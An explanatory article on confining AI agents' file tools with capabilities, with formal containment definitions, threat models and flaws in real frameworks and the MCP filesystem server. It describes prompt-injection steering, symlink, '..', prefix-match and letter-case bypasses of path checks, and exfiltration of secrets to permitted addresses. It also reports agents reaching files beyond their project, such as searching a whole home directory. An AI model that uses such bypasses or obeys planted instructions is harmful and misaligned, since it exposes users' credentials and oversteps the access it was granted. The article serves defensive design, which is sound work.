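# Confining an AI agent's file tools with capabilities, and the limits of the guarantee

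## File access, agent tools and capabilities

An AI agent combines a large language model with tools, which are functions that read files, run programs or fetch web pages when the model's output calls them. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work mostly on files, usually on the user's own computer, which also holds the user's documents, passwords and keys. A file tool is any function the agent can call to read, write, list, move or delete files. Confining the file tools means designing the software so that these tools can reach only a chosen part of the filesystem, called the workspace, whatever path the model supplies.

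Confinement, the task of restricting an untrusted program to the resources its user meant it to have, is an old problem in computer security. One family of techniques uses capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits operations on it, such as an open file. A program that works only through capabilities can use the files it holds references to but cannot access others by name.

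### From tool call to system call

A language model only produces text, so the program around it, the harness, opens files on its behalf, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose Ana starts an agent in her project directory, /home/ana/proj, and asks for a summary of docs/notes.txt. The harness sends her request to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured tool call containing a tool's name, say read_file, and an argument, the string "docs/notes.txt". The harness parses the call, may check it against its own rules or ask Ana to approve it, and then runs the function that implements the tool. That function makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, which for a file is usually open() with the path as an argument. The kernel finds the file and decides whether the process may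 open it. If so, the function reads the contents and the harness passes them to the model, which can then issue its next call. A session may include hundreds of these rounds.

Agents usually also have a shell tool, which runs command lines. The harness implements the built-in file tools itself, so it can inspect every path they receive. But a shell command starts another program that makes its own system calls, so rules on the built-in tools do not apply to it.

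Those rules vary widely. Zhong and colleagues compared how the built-in tools of six harnesses handle a path outside the project by default. Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot refuse access. Claude Code and OpenCode ask the user. Codex CLI asks before a read and refuses a write, and Cursor allows both. The harness applies these rules before the request reaches the kernel, which uses quite different criteria to make its own decision.

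According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, each file has separate sets of permission bits for its owner, its group and everyone else. The kernel chooses which set to apply by comparing the identity of the calling process with the file's owner and group. A harness that Ana starts runs under her user ID, as do its tools and the programs they launch, so they can read even files that only Ana may read. The open() call doesn't record who chose the path or why, so her text editor, her backup program and her agent all have the same access.

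Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is Unix file permissions, because a program that calls open() presents no credential with the request. They compare these permissions to a door without a lock that opens by itself for anyone who is allowed through.

This much authority matters more because the model cannot be relied on to ask only for the right files. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a project file, an issue report or a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) points out that defences inside the model make this rarer but do not prevent it. A careful design therefore assumes that the model may be steered and limits what it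 could then do.

In public reports, agents misuse files more often through ordinary error than through prompt injection. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They counted prompt injection as a cause in 21 and a wrong action by the model in 130. In one case, the user wanted a file in the project, but the agent searched the entire home directory. These counts are not rates, since people post about the losses they notice and a silent theft of credentials may go unreported. A limit on which files the tool can reach works the same way whether a bad path comes from an attacker or a mistake. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project.

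### Names and objects in a small filesystem

Ana's home directory holds one private file and one project:

```
/home/ana/
    .secrets            private, outside the workspace
    proj/               the workspace
        docs/
            notes.txt
        .env            passwords and keys for the project
        .git/           version history and git's settings
```

A path is a string of names separated by slashes. To resolve it, the kernel starts at the root directory if the path is absolute, meaning that it begins with a slash, or at the process's current directory if the path is relative. The kernel looks up the first name there, moves to the directory it finds, looks up the next name, and so on to the end. The name ".." refers to the parent directory, so from proj, the relative path ../.secrets leads to Ana's private file.

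At each step, the kernel looks up a directory entry, which pairs a name with an inode number. The inode is the filesystem's record of the file. It holds the file's owner, permission bits and the location of its data, but not its name. Suppose that .env is an entry in proj for inode 512. Ana can create a hard link by adding another entry for inode 512, docs/settings.txt. The Linux manual's *symlink(7)* calls a hard link indistinguishable from the original file, because both names refer to the same underlying object. If she deletes the name .env, the passwords are still there under docs/settings.txt. Hard links cannot refer to directories or to files on another filesystem.

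A symlink is a small file that holds a path. If docs/latest is a symlink containing ../../.secrets, a program that opens docs/latest gets /home/ana/.secrets, because the kernel substitutes the stored path and continues resolving it. The program cannot tell this from the string "docs/latest" alone. Because a symlink stores only a path, it can point to a directory, a location on another filesystem, or a file that does not exist yet.

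A mount attaches the tree of one filesystem at a directory of another. When Ana mounts an external drive at proj/data, that path refers to the drive's top directory instead of whatever was there before. Everything under proj looks like one tree, though part of it may be on a different device.

The last term is the file descriptor, the small number that open() returns. It is an index into the kernel's table of the process's open files, and later calls to read or write use it instead of the path. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)*, a descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if the path is later removed or comes to mean a different file. This is the property that matters most for confinement. For example, if a tool opens .env as descriptor 3, and another program then renames .env and puts a new file in its place, descriptor 3 still refers to the original file, inode 512. A process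 can also open a directory, and the resulting descriptor is a directory handle, from which the kernel can resolve relative paths.

People write rules for agents in terms of names because, as Commey observes, the model emits names and humans can read them. The operating system, however, acts on objects. The rule "Do not read .env" covers one directory entry in proj, but the contents it is meant to protect belong to inode 512, which docs/settings.txt also leads to.

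### Access lists and capabilities

Access control is usually described as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access list stores one column. For example, the system stores with the file .secrets a record that Ana may read and write it. Unix permission bits are a compact form of this record. A capability system stores the rows, so each program holds a list of the resources it can use.

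Miller and colleagues classify the supervisor that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966 as a pure capability system. In that design, every computation runs with a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a memory segment, and specifies whether the computation may read, write or execute it. The program refers to an object by its entry's position in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that has no entry. The file descriptor table of a Unix process works in much the same way.

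Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, though many people in the field came to regard them as formally equivalent because the table's rows and columns hold the same information. They point out that the table is a snapshot, which leaves out how a program specifies a resource and how permissions change over time. With access lists, a program designates a file by a separate name, such as a path, and the authority to use the file is recorded elsewhere and checked only when the system receives the name. With capabilities, designating a file always conveys the right to use it, because a single reference does both.

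A second difference between access lists and C-lists is granularity. An access list has to name its subjects, and because programs start and stop all the time, in practice it names something stable, like a user account. Each running program has its own C-list. This difference matters to Ana at least as much as the first, because an access list that names only "ana" cannot give her agent less access than her editor.

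### The confused deputy

The standard argument for joining name and authority is a story about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy told it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after the event, and called it nearly true because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could supply the name of a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the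 license and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considered the obvious checks the compiler could make on output files and found a problem with each. Refusing files in other directories would block users who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing files in SYSX would block users with proper access who wanted output there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. If the compiler refused only (SYSX)BILL, somebody would have to update it whenever another sensitive file appeared.

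Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The user lent it authority by running it, and the license gave it more. It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

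With capabilities, the compiler doesn't have to choose which authority to use when it writes a file. It holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. It writes each kind of output through the matching capability and never handles a file name. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe the same fix for Unix. A launcher with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has no right to open the billing file, it can't pass the compiler a descriptor for it.

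### The file tool as deputy

A file tool that takes a path from the model is in the same position as the compiler. The model supplies a name, as the Tymshare user did, and the tool opens the file with the authority of Ana's user ID, which the model does not have. If the path is ../.secrets, the kernel checks whether Ana may read the file. It is her own file, so the check passes and the tool returns the contents to the model without any component malfunctioning.

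Unlike the Tymshare user, who had no business with the billing file, Ana owns .secrets and chose to run the agent. The tool can still use authority she didn't mean to lend it, because the model picks the paths, and its choice may come from a sentence in a README by somebody who has no account on her machine. Even with no attacker involved, Ana asked only for a summary of some notes, and open() gives the tool no way to specify that limit.

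The repairs that failed for Hardy have similar problems in agent tools. A tool can reject every path outside proj, but Zhong and colleagues list legitimate reasons for an agent to access files there: programs read the user's configuration files, package managers write to shared directories, and people work on several projects at once. A tool can instead check paths against a list of sensitive names, but the list goes out of date. Either check lets docs/latest through if it examines only the path string.

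In the capability version, a trusted part of the harness opens /home/ana/proj/docs once and gives the file tool the resulting directory descriptor, and the tool looks up every name relative to it. On an ordinary Unix system, this doesn't confine the tool by itself, because the descriptor adds authority without removing any. The process still runs as Ana and can still call open() on /home/ana/.secrets unless something else prevents it. The descriptor alone also doesn't stop the kernel from following ".." or a symlink out of the directory. Miller and colleagues describe Unix file descriptors as "nearly, but not quite" equivalent to object capabilities, partly because ordinary access lists govern the sockets through which processes pass descriptors. Hardy wrote that some mixtures of the two approaches suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages.

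Even in a pure capability system, a deputy can get confused if its programmer is careless. Miller and colleagues give the example of someone who tries every key on the ring to open a door. A file tool with one handle for docs and another for Ana's tax records would make the same mistake if it tried each handle until one resolved the file name. To avoid this, the tool has to keep track of what each handle is for.

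### Three meanings of "capability"

A capability, in the sense used by Hardy and by Dennis and Van Horn, is an object reference. The strictest form is the object-capability model, in which code can affect only the objects it holds references to, and can get references only by starting with them, receiving them or creating objects. Copying a reference's visible label does not give access to the object. If a process sends the number of its file descriptor 3 in a message, the recipient can't use that number to reach the file, because its own descriptor 3 refers to some other file or to none.

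Linux also uses the word "capability" for a privilege bit. The traditional superuser bypasses every permission check on files, and Linux divides that power into separate bits that a process may have or lack. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE overrides nearly all permission checks on files, and CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process read any file and search any directory. These bits are ambient authority because they don't designate a particular file. In guides, the advice to "drop all capabilities" usually refers to these bits. Following it wouldn't stop Ana's agent from reading .secrets, because an ordinary process under her user ID needs no special privilege to read a file she owns.

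The third meaning is a permission string in the manifest or settings of an agent, a line along the lines of "read: docs/**", sometimes under the heading "capabilities". The harnesses in the comparison by Zhong and colleagues have close relatives of this. Claude Code and OpenCode accept custom rules for particular paths and tools, and most of the six let users write patterns for shell commands, for example to allow ls and deny git. Anyone can type such a string, and it opens no file. Some program has to read it, compare it with each request and enforce the result, which makes it a cousin of the access-list entry, with the same dependence on names. (Writers on AI also speak of a model's capabilities when they mean its abilities, which is a different matter altogether.)

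A harness can still use a permission string and an object reference together. When the session starts, the harness reads "read: docs/**", opens the docs directory, and gives the file tool a handle to it. From then on, the handle determines where the tool's lookups begin, and the string is a record of what Ana asked for.

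## Writing down what confinement means

A line such as "read: docs/**" records what Ana asked for, but nobody can test a harness against it until someone defines a violation. Jonathan Shapiro, who designed EROS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities, made this complaint about POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. He wrote in a mailing-list message that POSIX "does not have bugs. Only irritations", because it has no comprehensive definition of correct behaviour (Shapiro, 2005). The claim that a file tool is "restricted to the workspace" has the same weakness without a definition of which event is forbidden, at what moment, and what the adversary may do.

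### Lampson's problem and four goals

Lampson (1973) named the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The paper describes a customer who runs a service, a program somebody else wrote, on his own data. The customer wants to stop the service from reading or modifying anything he has not given it, and Lampson thought people already knew how to do this well enough. But the service might still do its job badly, which would leave wrong results as evidence, or leak the customer's data to the service's owner, usually without a trace. Lampson used "confinement" only for preventing leaks.

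Several of the leaks on Lampson's list use ordinary files. The service can write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, or create a temporary file and let the owner read it before the job ends. It can also keep the data and give it to the owner the next time the owner calls it, so Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. An agent that saves notes between sessions breaks this rule. Other leaks on the list use messages, the bill for the service, or covert channels, which are side effects, such as system load, that nobody intended for communication.

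Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. He rejected this as impractical, since even input and output involve calls to the supervisor, now called the kernel. He replaced it with a transitivity rule, under which a confined program may call programs the customer trusts, and any other program it calls must also be confined. The rule applies directly to the programs an agent starts through its shell tool.

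Ana is in the customer's position, and whoever plants instructions for her agent is in the position of the service's owner. But she can't take for granted the part that Lampson considered solved, because her agent runs with all her authority. For her, "confinement" covers four separate goals:

- No reads outside: the agent cannot obtain the contents of files outside the workspace.
- No writes outside: the agent cannot create, change, move or delete anything outside the workspace.
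- No later execution outside: nothing the agent writes in the workspace causes a program outside the sandbox to carry out the agent's instructions.
- No leak: data that the agent was allowed to read do not reach anyone Ana did not choose.

An agent can meet some of these goals and fail others. If it reads proj/.env, which is inside the workspace, and posts the passwords to a website, it fails only the last goal. If it writes a task file that Ana's editor runs when she next opens the folder, the agent has touched only files inside the workspace, but the task runs with her full authority and can read .secrets. Failing the execution goal can therefore undo the limits on reading and writing. The file tools can enforce those two limits by controlling what they open, so a formal definition can start with them.

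### The containment property

Let G be the directory that Ana grants, here proj. G stands for the directory itself, as a directory handle does, and not for the path /home/ana/proj. If Ana renames proj during the session, G is still the same directory. Let R(G, t) be the set of objects reachable from G at time t, which two rules define:

```
1.  G is in R(G, t).
2.  If a directory d is in R(G, t), and at time t it has an entry
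    other than ".." for an object o, then o is in R(G, t).
```

Nothing else belongs to the set. In the example workspace, R(G, t) contains proj, docs, notes.txt, .git with its contents, and inode 512, which holds the project's passwords. The file .secrets is not in the set because its only entry is in /home/ana, and the second rule excludes the ".." entry that leads there. A symlink in docs is itself in the set, but it does not add the file it points to. The designer must decide whether the set continues into a mounted drive or stops at the mount point.

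The containment property is then:

```
for every tool call c:   obj(c) is in R(G, t_c)
```

"Every tool call" includes calls that an adversary chose and calls that arrive while other programs are changing the workspace. Even one failure in a million calls violates the property.

The object obj(c) is what the kernel actually opens. It is identified by both its device and inode numbers, because inode numbers are unique only within one filesystem. For a call that creates or deletes a file, obj(c) is the directory whose entries change. A move can change two directories, and both must be in the set.

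The time of use, t_c, is the moment when the kernel opens the object or changes the directory. The set must be taken at that moment, because a set recorded at the start of the session would omit files the agent has since created and still include a file Ana has moved elsewhere for safety. If she moves notes.txt out of proj after a tool has opened it, the tool's descriptor still works and the property still holds, because it limits only what tools open. A tool that keeps files open between calls would need a stricter rule that applies to each read.

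A tester can check this property in a workspace where nothing else is running by listing the device and inode numbers reachable from proj, running a tool call, and comparing the opened descriptor with the list. A tool that refuses every request also passes, so usefulness needs separate tests. Lampson accepted the same limitation. He wanted any confined program to be unable to leak, but did not promise that every program would still work.

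### Why a test on the path string is weaker

Many tools instead require the path string to start with the root, /home/ana/proj. The table compares the two conditions for four requests. As before, docs/latest is a symlink to ../../.secrets.

| Path the tool receives | Starts with the root? | Object the kernel opens | In R(G, t)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/proj/docs/notes.txt | yes | notes.txt | yes |
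| /home/ana/proj/../.secrets | yes | .secrets | no |
| /home/ana/proj/docs/latest | yes | .secrets | no |
| docs/notes.txt (relative to proj) | no | notes.txt | yes |

The string condition accepts two requests that open the private file and rejects a harmless one. A tool can fix the last row by joining relative paths to the root before the test, and the second by resolving the ".." first. The symlink is harder, because the tool can't tell from the string whether latest is a symlink or an ordinary file. A path can also become unsafe just after it passes the test. If another program replaces docs with a symlink at that point, even the first request can open a file outside proj.

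Formal notation does not prevent this mistake. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) defines four security properties for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. One requires a tool's definition to stay as the user approved it, and another limits an agent to the permissions it was granted. The framework's capabilities are signed tokens that name a tool and restrict its parameters. None of the four properties refers to the file a tool opens, so an approved tool with a permitted argument could still follow docs/latest to .secrets. The framework addresses other problems, such as a server that changes its tools after approval. Acharya and Gupta state that nobody has implemented it yet.

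### What the adversary controls

Each assumption the designer makes about the adversary affects how hard containment is to satisfy and determines what Ana still has to trust.

If the model is compromised, the adversary chooses which tools to call and with what arguments, but the harness still runs its own code as written. Correct file tools are then enough to confine the model's file access to proj. The process still has all of Ana's authority, but none of its code uses that authority outside proj on the model's behalf. Ana has to trust the harness, its libraries and the kernel.

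If the agent runtime is compromised, the adversary runs code inside the harness process, perhaps through a malicious library. That code can ignore the file tools and call open() itself. The containment property then has to cover every system call the process makes, and it has to be enforced from outside the process. The kernel can do this, or a broker, which is a separate trusted process that performs file operations for the agent. Commey found that with a broker but no sandbox around the agent process, all ten attacks in which that process acted directly succeeded, while none succeeded with the sandbox.

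Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, a proposed operating system for agents, also assume that the attacker can run arbitrary code in the agent's environment. They still trust the hardware's isolation, a small kernel, the cryptography, and the source of the policies and human approvals. The source of the policies is easy to overlook on Ana's computer. If the harness reads its permission settings from a file in proj, anyone who can write to proj can change the limits.

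In a poisoned repository, the adversary prepares the files before the session begins, so even a model that nobody has steered can open .secrets when Ana asks it to summarise docs/latest. Ana can no longer trust the workspace's initial contents. But if nothing changes during a call, a tool can follow every symlink, check where the path ends, and open the object it checked.

That method fails when a concurrent process changes the tree between the check and the opening. Either the kernel has to combine the two steps, or Ana has to trust every process that can write to proj. The other process may be harmless, such as her editor or a build, but a compromised model with a shell tool can start a hostile one by running a command that leaves a program in the background. A designer who provides a shell and assumes the model is compromised therefore can't rule out hostile concurrent processes, unless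 something prevents such programs from running after the command ends.

The designer must also choose how the definition treats directories that move during a lookup. Suppose a tool has opened docs and is about to look up notes.txt when Ana moves docs out of proj. The tool then opens a file that has just left the workspace, which violates the property as written above. A designer who considers this harmless can require only that each directory was in the set when the tool entered it, but a tester needs to know which version applies.

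### One system's stated guarantee

Commey's macOS prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), is a useful example because it documents both its intended properties and its exclusions. The agent runs in a kernel sandbox and sends its requests to a broker. Commey assumes an adversary who controls the model, the runtime and any code the agent runs, knows the policy, and may have planted files in the workspace beforehand. He trusts the kernel and its sandbox, the broker, the operator who writes the policy, and the person who reviews requests that need approval, but not the programs that the broker starts.

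Of ZTAC's five stated properties, object-level authorization is the closest to containment. The broker decides about the object an operation will use, then checks at the time of use that it has reached that object. If it has not, the operation fails. The permitted set is smaller than R(G, t) because some operations, such as reading .env, require approval. Complete mediation means that the agent can affect files, programs and the network only through the broker. Without it, the broker's checks would cover only the requests that the agent chose to submit. Consistent confinement applies the same path rules, or stricter ones, to code that a permitted request starts.

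The other two properties concern the people who approve requests and check the log. An approval authorizes one execution of the reviewed request, on the reviewed object, by the agent that asked. The broker signs a record of each well-formed request before the request has any effect, so that someone can later detect changes to the log.

Object-level authorization is guaranteed only if nothing outside ZTAC changes the workspace during a request. Programs that ZTAC starts cannot still be running during a later request, because its sandbox prevents them from creating background processes. But if Ana's editor changes a directory during a request, the guarantee does not apply. ZTAC therefore fully covers threats from a compromised runtime and a poisoned repository, but only partly covers those from concurrent processes.

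Commey also excludes escapes from the kernel or its sandbox, side and covert channels, denial of service against the broker, and reviewers misled by a persuasive description. ZTAC's goal of no later execution does not cover files already in the workspace that developer tools execute without any action by the agent, and its goal of no leak does not cover secrets that the agent may read and then encodes in traffic to a permitted address. In Commey's evaluation, 2 of 74 attacks succeeded against the full system, and both sent an encoded secret to a permitted address. It is a good sign that the specification already excluded such leaks, but the exclusion does not protect users whose keys are sent this way.

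The sandboxed agent can read file metadata everywhere, so it can find out whether .secrets exists and how large it is. The containment property doesn't prevent this either, because a process can get a file's size from the kernel without opening the file. To close the gap, a designer would have to extend obj(c) to include files that a call only examines.

### Permission and authority

The containment property limits what a tool opens, but not everything that may happen as a result. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) describes this difference using the terms "permission" and "authority". A program has permission to use an object if it can access the object directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write the system's password file, but he may send messages to Alice, who has that permission. If Alice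 writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority to write the file.

The model in Ana's agent can only send text to the harness, so it has no permission to use any file, and an audit of its permissions would find no problem. However, its authority includes everything the harness will do in response to its text. With an unconfined file tool, that gives the model authority over all of Ana's files.

Nobody can calculate a program's eventual authority exactly, since it depends on how every program involved will behave. Miller therefore works with larger sets that are certain to contain it:

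```
eventual authority  ⊆  behaviour-based bound  ⊆  topology-only bound
```

The topology-only bound is based only on who can access what, on the assumption that every program will misuse its access. It is easy to calculate, but it rules out many safe arrangements. The behaviour-based bound is smaller because it also uses what is known about some of the programs. If an object is outside either bound, the program can never affect it, at least by the overt means that Miller's analysis covers. A list of permissions gives no such assurance, as Bob's case shows. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal versions for a small object-oriented language.

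For Ana's unsandboxed harness, the topology-only bound includes .secrets. She can exclude it only by relying on the file tool's behaviour, which she can't do if she assumes the runtime is compromised. A kernel sandbox that leaves the process only a handle to proj removes its direct access to .secrets, but .secrets stays within the topology-only bound because Ana's editor can read files in proj and also open .secrets. To exclude it, she has to rely on the editor not to act on what the agent writes, and she has little reason to if the editor runs task files. An agent can therefore satisfy containment on every call and still gain authority outside the workspace.

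### The constructor test

Capability systems make it possible to bound a program's authority before it runs. In the object-capability model, a new program can reach objects only through the references it starts with, the objects it creates and the references that others give it.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare running a confined program to using a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. The answers may be wrong, but the calculator has no wires, so it cannot send your figures to anyone. In a capability system, the references a program starts with play the role of wires, because the program uses them to communicate with the outside.

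EROS and its predecessor KeyKOS made this inspection part of the operating system. In EROS, a component called a constructor creates every program. A developer puts the program's code and initial capabilities into a constructor and seals it. A customer can then ask whether the programs it produces will be confined, before starting one and giving it any data. The constructor does not examine the code. In another message, Shapiro set out how it classifies each initial capability:

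1. It is safe if it belongs to a small group of kernel capabilities that are safe by definition.
2. It is safe if it is both read-only and "weak".
3. It is safe if it leads to another sealed constructor whose own products pass the test.
4. Otherwise, the program is unconfined.

The word "weak" matters because a program with read-only access to a container could otherwise fetch a capability for writing to a file from it and use that capability to leak data. When a program fetches a capability through a weak one, the system downgrades the fetched capability to weak and read-only, so everything reachable through it is also read-only, however many steps away. The third rule lets a developer build a large confined system from smaller ones, because each constructor relies on the certificates of those below it.

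The constructor tests each capability when the developer installs it, so answering the customer's question later takes a single yes-or-no lookup. The test is conservative and rejects a program that holds a dangerous capability but never uses it, because the constructor does not predict what code will do. The test does not cover whatever the customer supplies, which counts as authorized. According to slides by Shapiro (2004), the designers had verified the mechanism but not the EROS implementation.

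### Conditions for using the test on an ordinary system

A harness on Linux or macOS could imitate the constructor by listing the references a tool process starts with and approving the list. The result would mean what it meant in EROS only if several conditions held.

The process must have no way to reach files except through its references. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the Unix command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", which copies a file. The shell opens both files and passes the descriptors to the program cat. Cat needs only these descriptors, but it still runs with the user's full authority, so inspecting them would not prove that cat is confined. The kernel must prevent the process from opening files by absolute path and from using a directory handle to look up files outside the granted tree.

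The list must also be complete. Shapiro's slides treat a Unix process's current directory and root directory as capabilities, along with its file and socket descriptors. A process may inherit open descriptors from the program that started it. It may also be able to control the user's other processes or contact local services, and a service with more privilege can open files on its behalf. As with the constructor's third rule, anything the process can call, and any program it starts, must be confined itself or trusted not to help the process escape.

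Read-only access must extend to everything reached through it. An ordinary Unix directory descriptor does not guarantee this. When a harness opens docs for reading and gives the descriptor to a tool, the tool can use it to open notes.txt for writing if Ana's permissions allow it. The descriptor is not weak in Shapiro's sense, so the kernel or a broker must enforce a read-only grant separately.

Finally, other programs must not bring outside objects into the granted tree without the harness detecting it. Any process running as Ana can add or replace an entry in proj, so R(G, t) can grow after the inspection even if the tool process holds only the same handle throughout.

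If all these conditions hold, inspecting the starting references can establish the limits on reading and writing. The leak goal is harder to meet for most agents, because the harness sends what it reads to a model on somebody else's server. Under the constructor's rules, that connection would make the program unconfined unless Ana supplied it herself. She also supplies the writable handle to proj. The test counts both as authorized, so it does not cover what the model's provider does with the text or what Ana's editor does with the files.

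## Checking a path before opening it

Most file tools try to satisfy the containment property by testing the path string the model supplied and calling open() if it passes. Each test is a prediction about which object the kernel will find. The usual tests differ in how much of the kernel's lookup they reproduce, and each is wrong for some inputs.

### Four checks and what defeats them

The simplest test compares the beginning of the path with the root of the workspace:

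```
root = "/home/ana/proj"
if not path.startswith(root): refuse
open(path)
```

Suppose Ana keeps last year's version of the project in /home/ana/proj-old. The path /home/ana/proj-old/.env begins with the same 14 characters as the root, so the tool opens it, although proj-old is a sibling of the workspace. Comparing whole names closes this gap, because the path must then either equal the root or continue with a slash. The test still accepts /home/ana/proj/../.secrets, so the next step is to remove the ".." before comparing:

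```
clean = normalize(root + "/" + path)     # docs/../x becomes x
if not inside(clean, root): refuse       # inside() compares whole names
open(clean)
```

Here `normalize` works only on the path's text, deleting each ".." together with the name before it. The *path_security* module in the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit includes a variant of the check that doesn't need to know the root. It keeps a count as it goes through a relative path, adding one for each ordinary name and subtracting one for each "..", and rejects the path if the count falls below zero. The path `docs/../notes.txt` passes and `docs/../../.secrets` fails. The module also tests for absolute paths, because Python silently discards the root when a program joins an absolute path to it.

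The symlink docs/latest still defeats this check, because the requested path contains no "..". Symlinks to directories can also make a tool check one file and open another. If docs/shared is a symlink to a directory elsewhere, docs/shared/../notes.txt simplifies to docs/notes.txt, but a Unix kernel follows the link first and then looks for notes.txt in the parent of the directory it reached. A tool that checks the simplified path must therefore open the simplified path too. Neil (2025) notes in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article on the Go programming language's blog, that Windows simplifies the path before following links.

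Checking only the text of a path does little to stop an attacker who can plant files. One configuration that Commey compared with ZTAC accepted only relative paths without ".." and allowed only listed programs and hosts. Of the 15 filesystem attacks in his suite, 11 succeeded against it.

To detect symlinks, a tool has to consult the filesystem. The library function realpath follows every symlink in a path and returns the absolute path of the place where it ends:

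```
real = realpath(root + "/" + path)
if not inside(real, realpath(root)): refuse
open(real)
```

For docs/latest, realpath returns /home/ana/.secrets, and the tool rejects the path. The tool also runs realpath on the root, because a symlink above proj would otherwise make the comparison fail for every file.

This check can fail when a path's target does not exist yet. The standard realpath reports an error for a missing file, so a tool that creates files typically resolves the parent directory and appends the new name. Suppose docs/todo.txt is a symlink to ../../todo.txt, which does not exist. The tool gets an error, treats docs/todo.txt as a new file, and accepts the path because its parent, docs, is inside proj. When the tool creates the file, the kernel follows the symlink and writes the text to /home/ana/todo.txt. To avoid this, the tool has to distinguish a missing file from a dangling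 symlink, which exists but whose target does not.

Even a perfect containment check treats everything in proj alike, including the passwords in .env and git's settings. Designers therefore add lists of patterns that the path must or must not match:

```
rel = path relative to root
if matches(rel, deny) or not matches(rel, allow): refuse
open(root + "/" + rel)
```

On a Mac, whose filesystem ignores letter case by default, .ENV and .env refer to the same file. If the deny list contains .env and the tool compares it with the requested string, a request for .ENV passes the check and exposes the passwords in the file. Comparing the deny list with the output of realpath fixes this for existing files, since on macOS realpath returns each name as the disk stores it. A new file has no stored name yet, so the fix doesn't cover it. Commey found this flaw in his own broker when a write to .VSCODE/tasks.json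 matched none of the rules, even though the editor would later open the file as .vscode/tasks.json. He changed the broker to ignore case when matching rules.

Deny lists also go out of date, as Hardy pointed out. An allow list fails more safely, because forgetting an entry blocks a useful file instead of exposing a private one. Checking a path against either kind of list does not detect a hard link to a protected file.

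### What current frameworks do

The file tools in Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, combine these checks. According to the documentation, Pydantic's *FileSystem*, they resolve every path before any input or output. The target must be inside a root directory, by default the agent's working directory, both as written and after the tools follow any symlinks. Patterns for denied and read-only files ignore letter case and also apply to a symlink's target, so a link to .env is treated like .env itself. The search tools check each entry they find and don't descend into a linked directory outside the root.

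By default, Pydantic's standard list stops the model from changing .git, .env and common key files, but not from reading them. Ana has to add .env to the denied patterns to keep the model from reading the passwords. Some storage backends can't resolve symlinks, and for those the tools check only the text of the path. Setting the root to "/" turns the containment check off.

According to Docker's *Filesystem Tool*, Docker's agent tools don't restrict paths by default, so absolute paths and ".." can reach anything the agent process can until the user configures a list of allowed or denied directories. If the lists conflict, the deny list takes precedence. Once either list exists, the tools resolve symlinks before checking whether a path is inside a listed directory, and they reject dangling symlinks, including those in parent directories, which closes the gap in the todo.txt example. With an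 allow list, the tools also open each allowed directory in advance and start their lookups from it, so the limit applies again when they open the file.

That later limit doesn't enforce the deny list. Docker's sample configuration allows the working directory and the user's home directory, but denies ~/.ssh and ~/.aws. An open handle on the home directory can be used to reach .ssh like anything else there, so the earlier path check has to block it. The sample would also let Ana's agent read /home/ana/.secrets, because the deny list doesn't mention it.

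The MCP toolkit's safe_join function resolves a path and then compares it with the resolved root. This check, described as "gold-standard" in the module, is a strong one among those that only examine a path. It catches "..", absolute paths and symlinks.

All three projects return an error when a path fails, and Pydantic and Docker pass the error to the model so that it can try another path. Any of these checks will catch an ordinary mistake, such as an agent trying to access Ana's home directory by accident. But Pydantic calls its check "a guardrail, not isolation", and both Pydantic and the MCP toolkit warn that somebody can swap in a symlink after the check.

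### Two flaws in the MCP filesystem server

The MCP project publishes reference servers, programs that show developers how to offer tools through the protocol. One server gives a model tools for working with files and restricts those tools to directories the user lists. In July 2025, the project disclosed two flaws in that restriction, each with a CVE number (a public identifier for a security flaw).

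GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-53110, reports that earlier versions of the Filesystem MCP server could allow access to unintended files if the prefix of their path matched an allowed directory. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security researcher's blog post, traces the flaw to a function that compared the two paths with `startsWith`. A user who allowed `proj` would also have given the model access to `proj-old`. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, a security company's analysis of the patch, reports that the fix added a function, `isPathWithinAllowedDirectories`, to check whether a path belongs to an allowed directory.

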